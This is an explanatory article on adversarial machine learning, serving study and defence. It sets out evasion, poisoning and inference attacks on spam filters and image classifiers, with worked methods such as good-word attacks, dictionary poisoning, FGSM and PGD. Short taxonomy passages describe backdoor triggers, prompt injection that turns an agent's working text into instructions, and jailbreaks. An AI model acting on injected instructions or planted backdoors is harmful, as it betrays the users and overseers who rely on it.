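# Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning: Evasion, Poisoning and Inference

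## What the attacker can change, know and want

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. These attacks can work even when the code has no mistakes, unlike most attacks on ordinary software, which exploit a bug that the vendor can repair once someone finds it. A spam filter or an image classifier learns its behaviour from examples, and the patterns it learns hold only on average, so a person who chooses its inputs or supplies some of its training examples can steer its output.

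Researchers sort most of these attacks into three families. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or the training process. In an inference attack, the attacker works out a secret from what the model reveals, such as whether a certain patient's record was in a medical data set.

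### How a model learns from examples

Supervised learning, the setting for most of this work, starts from examples with known answers. To build an email filter, a developer collects $n$ messages, turns each into a list of numbers $x$ (its features, for instance how often each word occurs) and attaches a label $y$, "spam" or "legitimate". These pairs are the training data $D$. The model is a function $f_w$ from features to labels, and $w$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which function it is. A loss $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ measures how wrong an answer is, with zero for a correct one. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

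$$w^* = \arg\min_w L(D, w), \qquad L(D, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

Developers often add a term that penalises complicated functions, so that the model does not simply memorise its examples.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set out the problem in this form. They also name an assumption that usually comes with it, stationarity, which means that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. An attacker has good reason to break that assumption deliberately.

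Training usually uses the gradient, a list of slopes that gives how fast the loss rises when each parameter increases slightly. The training program repeatedly moves each parameter a small step against its slope. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, gives how fast the loss rises when a pixel or word count increases slightly. The best-known attacks on image classifiers use this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

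Classical models are simple enough for a person to inspect. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then multiplies those frequencies as if the words were independent. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A basic support vector machine also computes a weighted sum, but its training picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In these simple versions of all three, a word contributes a fixed amount to the score (for naive Bayes, to its logarithm) whatever the rest of the message contains. Anyone who has the weights can therefore list the most useful words to add or remove.

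A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. It builds its own intermediate features from raw pixels or text, and it may have billions of parameters. Because no single weight corresponds to a word or pixel, the effect of a change depends on everything else in the input, and the attacker has to compute a new gradient for each case. The effect of altering a few training examples is also harder to calculate, because a deep network's loss has many minima, whereas that of a logistic regression has only one.

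Researchers had already studied the problem in simpler models before they found it in deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first studies to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message would get it past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, when work on image networks brought it wide attention.

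### The three families as mathematical problems

Evasion is a search for a small change $\delta$ to an input whose correct label is $y$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \ell(f_w(x + \delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker alters the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, under some stated measure of size. An altered input that the model mislabels is an adversarial example.

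The budget suits images, where a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person. It suits other material less well. A malicious program, for example, must still do its damage after the attacker edits it, and limiting the number of altered bytes doesn't guarantee that. Biggio and Roli therefore replace the budget with a set of permitted modifications that depends on the application. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also allows for an attacker who can submit any input. A model that withstands every change smaller than $\varepsilon$ can still fail against that attacker. The same paper adds that if an attacker can succeed without causing a labelling error, the adversarial example framework may miss something important about the system's security.

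Poisoning is an optimisation on two levels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; A(w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* = \arg\min_w L(D \cup D_p, w)$$

Here $D_p$ is the data the attacker inserts, and $A$ scores how well the resulting model serves the attacker, for instance by the number of legitimate messages it blocks. The attacker makes the outer choice, and the victim's training run carries out the inner one. To score a candidate $D_p$ exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it, which for large models takes so much compute that attackers have to approximate the score. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or phrase chosen by the attacker. $A$ is then higher for a model that works normally on all other inputs.

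An inference attack is a guess $\hat{s} = g(z)$ about a secret $s$. The evidence $z$ may be the model's answers to queries, its parameters, or updates sent during training. The attacker chooses the guessing rule $g$ to maximize the probability of a correct guess. In membership inference, the secret is one bit, whether a given record was in the training data. In reconstruction it is the record itself, and in model extraction it is the model's parameters or behaviour. Only the improvement in success rate over the best guess possible without the model counts as a leak. For example, if half the candidate records were in the training data, a coin toss identifies membership correctly half the time.

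Engineers also use the word "inference" to mean running a trained model on new inputs, which causes confusion in this literature. The first draft of the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) uses it this way when it refers to the "testing (inference) phases" of a system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current final edition of that taxonomy, uses both senses. An "inference attack" is always an attempt to learn a secret, while an "inference-time attack" can be plain evasion.

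### Describing an attacker

A threat model states what a defender assumes about the attacker, and a claim that a system is secure means little without one. It covers the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack takes place, and what the attacker knows and can change.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals for attacks on predictive models. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the outputs that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, which in this field includes the model's parameters as well as personal data. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the difference between availability and integrity with a program that watches a network for intruders. An attacker violates integrity by getting one break-in classified as normal traffic, and violates availability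 by causing so many errors that the administrators switch the program off. For privacy, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes an attacker who recovers an enrolled user's biometric trait by sending as few queries as possible to a recognition system and watching the labels it returns.

Attackers' goals also differ in breadth. In the older usage, a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs or a particular victim, while an indiscriminate attack seeks any error. Some later papers call an attack "targeted" when it aims for a specific wrong label. Biggio and Roli distinguish the two meanings by saying that an attack of this second kind aims for a "specific" error rather than a "generic" one.

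Poisoning attacks happen during training, evasion attacks target the deployed model at test time, and inference attacks also mostly happen after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities an attacker might have: control over the model's parameters, test inputs, source code or some of the training data, and the ability to submit queries. They also describe a restriction, the "label limit", under which an attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant a trigger during training and present it later at test time.

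Federated learning gives outsiders more access. Many participants, such as phones or hospitals, keep their own data and each compute an update to a shared model. A server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and sends the new model back for another round. This is attractive because the server never receives the raw data. But a dishonest participant can send any update, including one that no data set would have produced. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning. Updates from honest participants also depend on private records, so anyone who can read those updates can use them to attempt an inference attack.

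Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically of the features and the type of model but not the data or the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, develop an attack against the surrogate and try it on the target. Attacks often transfer from one model to another.

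Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders test against attackers who do, because this approximates the worst case and because secrets leak. Barreno and colleagues follow standard security practice in treating the learning algorithm as public knowledge. The value of such a test depends on the attack used, since a defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with that defence in mind. Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the defences as part of the white-box setting.

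Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. An attacker needs at least a rough idea of the features a model uses, because adding code that never runs to a malicious program achieves nothing against a detector that watches what programs do when they run. Black-box attacks can also differ enormously in the resources they require. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of research on adversarial examples, finds the white-box and black-box labels too coarse and also considers the attacker's access to data, computing resources, and the code and settings used in training.

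### From the 2006 taxonomy to NIST's 2026 draft

The classification goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who divided attacks into eight kinds along three axes. An attack was causative if it influenced training and exploratory if it did not; it was targeted or indiscriminate; and it violated integrity or availability. Researchers now call causative attacks poisoning. Exploratory attacks included evasion and probing a system to discover its state. The scheme had no category for privacy violations, so the theft of training data did not clearly fit. Later versions, including the one in Biggio and Roli, added privacy as a third kind of violation.

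NIST published a draft taxonomy in October 2019, replaced it with a new draft in March 2023, published a final version in January 2024 and revised that in March 2025. The 2025 edition treats predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images, and gives each type of attack an identifier. It also lists a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get round the restrictions a developer has put on a model's outputs. The 2024 edition called this class "abuse", and Vassilev said in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits. According to the report, parts of cryptography rest on proofs of security, but the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt many protections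 because they appear to work.

Several categories in the NIST taxonomy have no counterpart in the 2006 scheme, or only a partial one. One is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material in the same stream of text, so an attacker's words can act as instructions. The attacker may type them directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page or email that the model will later process. Like evasion, prompt injection works through the input at test time, but the change need not be small, and there is often no single correct label for the model to get wrong.

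Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model consume far more computation or time than usual. They threaten availability even though the model's answer can be correct, and the attacker only needs to be able to submit queries.

Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through components that someone else made, such as a data set, a software library or a pretrained model. Many of these attacks are forms of poisoning, but the damage may be done before the component arrives, in a training run that the defender never observed.

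Researchers have not settled on one way to classify attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST's taxonomy and its main rivals each cover only part of the field. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, propose sorting attacks by direction instead: from data to model, from model to data, from data to data and from model to model. Their strongest argument is that attacks interact. For example, poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and a copied model can help an attacker craft adversarial examples. The drawback is that their scheme puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions, although defenders face the two at different stages and need different tools against them. For choosing a defence, the older approach of classifying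 attacks by stage and access remains more useful.

Recent official work has concentrated on agents, systems in which a model plans and takes actions through other software. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) named indirect prompt injection and poisoned models among the distinctive risks in a request for information on agent security that closed in March 2026. A successful injection can corrupt an agent's answer and, if the agent has the necessary access, make it send messages or change files. On November 9, 2026, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and the draft has a separate index for them. It is open for comment until December 18, so its categories may still change, and the March 2025 report remains the latest final edition.

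The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to refer to the systems that earlier editions, including the 2025 one, called "AI", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs US federal agencies to use the new term. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "SI" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence" for now, and agencies don't have to change their older documents. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

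## Spam filters: adding harmless words and corrupting the training mail

In the early 2000s, statistical spam filters classified messages mainly by their words, which made them vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning. Between 2004 and 2012, researchers worked out both attacks on filters simple enough to check by hand. Large mail providers now run more complex systems, so the error rates from those years no longer apply, but the reason the attacks work can still be understood from the arithmetic.

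### How a filter scores a message

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in naive Bayes into a sum. For a message with words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the filter computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. The first term is a fixed bias. Each term in the sum is the weight of one word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum, but its training adjusts all the weights together instead of counting each word separately. Both are linear classifiers.

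Suppose a filter gives "lottery" a weight of +3 and "winner" a weight of +2, with a bias of −1 and a threshold of 0. A message with both words scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "attached", weighted −1.5 each, and "Thursday", weighted −1.2. The score falls by 4.2 to −0.2, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described adding such words as one of the most common techniques that spammers used.

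### The game between filter and spammer

Every change to a message costs the spammer something, if only because a pitch padded with irrelevant words sells less. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which each change has a cost and each delivered spam message has a payoff. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the payoff. If every word costs the same to add, the best plan is to add the word with the most negative weight first, then the next most negative, until the score reaches the threshold.

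One test of adding harmless words used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A standard naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

The filter's reply is to work out what a spammer who plays this way would send. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of an original $x$. The probability of seeing a message $x'$ as spam is then the total probability of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into it:

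$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The adjusted filter treats a message as suspicious if a few very harmless words keep it just below the spam threshold, because the spammer's optimal plan produces such messages. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the adjusted filter missed 164 spam messages and the standard filter missed 408.

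These results depend on strong assumptions about what each side knows. Each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows every weight, and the filter's designer knows that the spammer is still planning against the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues also repeated the game and found that the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Once spammers used a harmless word heavily, the filter learned to associate it with spam. The spammers dropped the word, it became harmless again, and they went back to using it.

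### Finding harmless words without the weights

A real spammer has to find out which words help a message get past the filter. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so much spam already contained them that the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. Words that were common in public text, such as Reuters news articles, but rare in an archive of spam worked much better. An attacker could find these words without any contact with the filter.

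A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. The attack starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are usually close to the threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words to the blocked version, one per test. Any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. In the example above, adding "Thursday" would get a message scoring 0.3 past the filter but not one scoring 4, so the attack needs a borderline message. A longer version of the attack also ranks the harmless words by testing them alongside spam-like ones.

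| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages) | Logistic regression: words added (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First harmless words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest harmless words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes in normal use, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but adding nine words was enough to defeat it. It gave a few words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words could exploit them. Training it to prefer smaller weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

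Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that an attacker can get spam past a linear filter with at most twice the fewest possible changes, if the filter records only whether each word is present. Their algorithm starts from any message that the filter accepts and lists its differences from the spam that the attacker wants to send. It tries to undo each difference, then to replace two differences with one, and keeps every step that the filter still accepts. It stops when no step works. The bound holds because, if fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would lower the spam score more than the two least useful current ones together, and the algorithm would have found that swap.

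The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words, so the attacker can find an evasion that changes few words without reconstructing the whole filter. Full reconstruction is harder because finding out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. On the Hotmail filters, more than half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of word changes, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attack never found a borderline pair to start from, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression.

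The attack required a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes with a list of 23,000 words. A list of 1,000 common words reduced the median to 25,000. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million emails past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

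Frequent retraining was the only effective defence they found. When spammers added words, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and logistic regression blocked over 99% less. After retraining on mail that included altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the new attacks used the same word lists as the altered spam in the retraining data, so the test shows how quickly an old list stops working, but not how the filters would handle a new one. Retraining also exposes a filter to poisoning, because it learns from mail that anyone can send, including attackers.

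### Corrupting the training mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends unwanted messages filled with words from ordinary mail. The paper assumes that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the victim will correctly label every attack message as spam. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) describes an attacker who ensures that label by sending from an address already known for spam.

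For each word $w$, SpamBayes compares the share of spam messages that contain it, $s(w)$, with the share of legitimate messages that do, $h(w)$:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

A score near 0 points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam. A word that occurs in 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 1,000 spam messages scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 0.09, so it is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word and the victim labels them as spam, the word occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages. That is 10%, the same share as in legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.5. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the word no longer affects the classification.

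Rarer words change even more. In a mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, a word found in ten legitimate messages and no spam starts with a score of 0. After 101 attack messages, its score is about 0.91, so it counts strongly towards spam. SpamBayes pulls a word's score towards a neutral value when the word has appeared in only a few messages, but this has little effect here because the word has now appeared in 111.

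SpamBayes scores a message between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of its most telling words. By default it accepts messages that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure". Raising a word's score can never lower the score of a message that contains it, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should use the dictionary attack, which puts as many words as possible into the attack emails.

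Nelson and colleagues tested the attack with training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. At that point most users would switch the filter off, and all the spam would reach them.

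That 1% understates how much the attacker has to send. Each message contains tens of thousands of words, and 204 such messages held 6.4 times as much text as the original training set. A limit on message length would stop this version, but the attacker could spread the words over more messages.

The dictionary attack degrades the filter for all legitimate mail, unlike a backdoor, which doesn't affect ordinary inputs. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which aims to block one expected message. For instance, a company competing for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of its rival and the rival's products and staff, so that the filter would hide the rival's bid. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of targets. The experiment used only 20 targets,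 so the percentage is rough.

### Computing the most damaging training example

The dictionary attack relies on general knowledge of which words people use. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead computed where a single bad training example would do the most harm. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, but it applies to support vector machines generally.

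The attacker picks a label $y_c$ for the bad example and then searches for the features $x_c$ that maximise the loss on a separate set of $m$ examples:

$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the machine trained on the original data plus the bad example, and each label $y_k$ is +1 or −1. An example adds nothing to the sum if it is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and adds more the further it is on the wrong side.

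Choosing $x_c$ is difficult because every change to it changes the trained machine. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples on the edge of the gap between the classes, inside the gap, or on the wrong side of the boundary. When $x_c$ moves very slightly, the same examples usually remain support vectors, and those exactly on the edge have to stay there. These conditions form a system of linear equations whose solution gives the rate at which the boundary shifts as $x_c$ moves. The attacker can therefore compute which direction raises the loss fastest, move $x_c$ a small step that way, update the machine, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

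Biggio and colleagues copied an image of a real digit, gave it the wrong label, and then optimised the image to increase the classifier's error. They tested the attack on telling 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s and 4s from 0s, with 100 training images each time. Adding one optimised image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The unoptimised copy did much less damage. During optimisation, the image of a 7 came to look more like a 1.

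These were single runs on very small training sets, and the results varied a good deal when the experimenters repeated the attack on other samples. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the label. An attacker who doesn't know the training data can collect similar data instead, but controlling the label is harder, and a spammer whose messages are always labelled as spam can't do it.

### Defences and their costs

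The most direct defence is to measure how each new message affects the filter's accuracy. Nelson and colleagues called their version Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trained the filter with and without the new message, and counted how many more test messages it got wrong with the new message included. They did this five times for each message and averaged the results. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two groups perfectly.

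RONI requires several training runs for every message it checks, which takes little computation for a word-counting filter but a great deal for a large network. It also failed to detect the focused attack, because those messages do not worsen the filter's classification of mail that has already arrived. On the SpamBayes mailing list, one developer suggested implementing RONI anyway to stop the cruder attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

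Another approach leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and changes the filter's thresholds. Since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, Nelson and colleagues set new thresholds from the scores of messages held back from training. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were poisoned, so the user would still have had to sort that mail by hand.

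Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a small share of unusual examples can't move far. One simple method, called data sanitisation, is to discard the examples furthest from the rest before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class. Some measured the distance to the class average, one measured the distance to the nearest neighbours, and another measured how badly an initial model fitted the example. All the older attacks they tried failed against these defences.

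Koh and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks. Defences that look at near neighbours are easy to evade, because poisoned examples placed close together are one another's neighbours. Bunching them this way barely weakens the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression, the researchers proved that, under fairly mild conditions, two distinct poisoned examples, one in each class and repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set could. Defences based on averages are harder to shift with a few examples, so against those the researchers searched for the most harmful position that the defence would still accept. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam filter trained on Enron mail rose from 3% to 24% whichever defence was in place. The attacker in this test knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could choose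 labels, so 24% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Sanitisation still stops careless attackers, but it also removes honest examples, including unusual ones that the filter may need to recognise rare kinds of mail.

Another option is to limit how much any one message, sender or word can affect the result. Penalising large weights during training limits each example's influence, but Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty could make matters worse by preventing the model from fitting the few poisoned examples. In a support vector machine, an example stops affecting the boundary once the model classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin, so the poisoned examples that the model couldn't fit continued to affect it.

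A provider could instead cap the number of training messages it accepts from one sender. In the example of the 100 poisoned messages, a cap of ten would leave the word's score at about 0.17 instead of 0.5. But a spammer with many addresses can get round the cap, and the filter would learn more slowly from a real spam campaign sent from one address. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports another proposal, in which the filter treats common words as neutral and relies on words that an outsider could not guess. This gives up some useful evidence and offers little protection against a business rival who knows the victim's vocabulary.

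Naive Bayes is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because it keeps a single set of word frequencies for all spam, which every poisoned message distorts. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* proposes several sets, so that poisoned messages can form their own group and leave the others mostly intact. The filter then has to estimate more frequencies from the same mail, and someone still has to decide which group contains the poisoned messages.

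### Newer filters

Filters built on neural networks take account of word order and context, so a few added words have less influence on the result. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six such filters that they had trained on public mail collections. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam reduced accuracy only slightly, much less than altering the words that most influenced the classification. One filter was an LSTM, a network that reads a message in order and carries information forward. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4% when the attack replaced selected words with a token it did not recognise, and to 64.4% when the attack inserted extra letters into such words. The LSTM was the easiest target because the attack used its scores to choose the words, although the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language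 model, dropped almost as far.

Adding harmless words can still fool some filters built on language models. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, adapted two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to filter spam. They used a gradient-based attack on a support vector machine to find words that made spam look legitimate, then added those words, on their own or in sentences, to messages for the language models. Both models were susceptible. However, they processed only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so text inserted near the beginning may have worked partly by pushing the spam past that limit. The study also reports a "data poisoning" attack, but this meant training a filter on one collection of mail and testing it on another, and no attacker inserted anything.

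Neither study attacked a filter that a large mail provider runs. Hotoğlu and colleagues note that Gmail applies hundreds of rules to each message, and cite a figure of 99.9% for the share of spam, phishing and malware it blocks. That figure covers everyday mail, nearly all of it from senders who have not tuned their messages to evade Gmail, so it gives little idea of how much tuned mail Gmail would block.

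## Image classifiers: small changes that alter the label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries. An attacker can alter every entry by an amount too small to notice. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that it labels none correctly when attacked within this budget.

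### Following the gradient

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradient descent to change an input in small steps that lowered the classifier's score, while keeping the total change within a limit. They tested the method on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. The descent sometimes led to regions far from any real data, where the score was flat and gave no direction, so they added a term that pulled the input towards real examples of the class they wanted to imitate.

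In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks trained on photographs had the same weakness. They searched for a small change $\delta$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \ell(f_w(x+\delta), t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^D$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $c$ sets the weight given to the size of the change. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, and other networks also misclassified many of them.

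Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes work because their effects add up. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 8/255, or about 0.031, and lowers the others by the same amount. Each change adds about 0.00031 to the score, and together they add

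$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical effect would be $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.00031$, or about 0.017. The aligned change has about 55 times the effect, although it moves no single value further. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values, a common input size for larger networks. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

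A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image its loss is roughly a straight slope, $\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell$. With a cap of $\varepsilon$ on each value, the change that raises this approximation most moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x), y)\right)$$

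It needs only one gradient computation, about as much work as one step of training on that image.

### Smaller steps and better losses

FGSM uses the slope at the original image for the whole distance, although the slope may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

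$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^{k}), y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ resets any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the permitted colour range to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker may run it several times. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a typical step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A value that starts at its original level can reach the limit in four steps, so a 10-step or 20-step attack has steps left to reverse changes that no longer help.

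Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to searching for the smallest change, but with a different loss. A network's last layer produces a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class, and a further function converts the logits into probabilities. When one logit is far above the rest, its probability is so close to 1 that the computed slope can round to zero, and an attack that follows the slope stops moving. Carlini and Wagner therefore worked with the logits themselves:

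$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The second term stops falling once the wrong label $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$, and after that the search only shrinks the change. To keep colours in range, the attack writes the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$ and searches over $v$, which can take any value. It also tries different values of $c$ to find the smallest that succeeds. The attack defeated defensive distillation, a well-regarded defence that made the slopes of the probabilities vanish but left images no further from a wrong label.

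All these attacks have settings, and a researcher who tests a new defence with a badly chosen step size will overestimate its robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) removed most of the need to choose settings with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other targets specific wrong labels with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which a defender cannot weaken by scaling all the logits by a constant. The third component searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and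 in all cases but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

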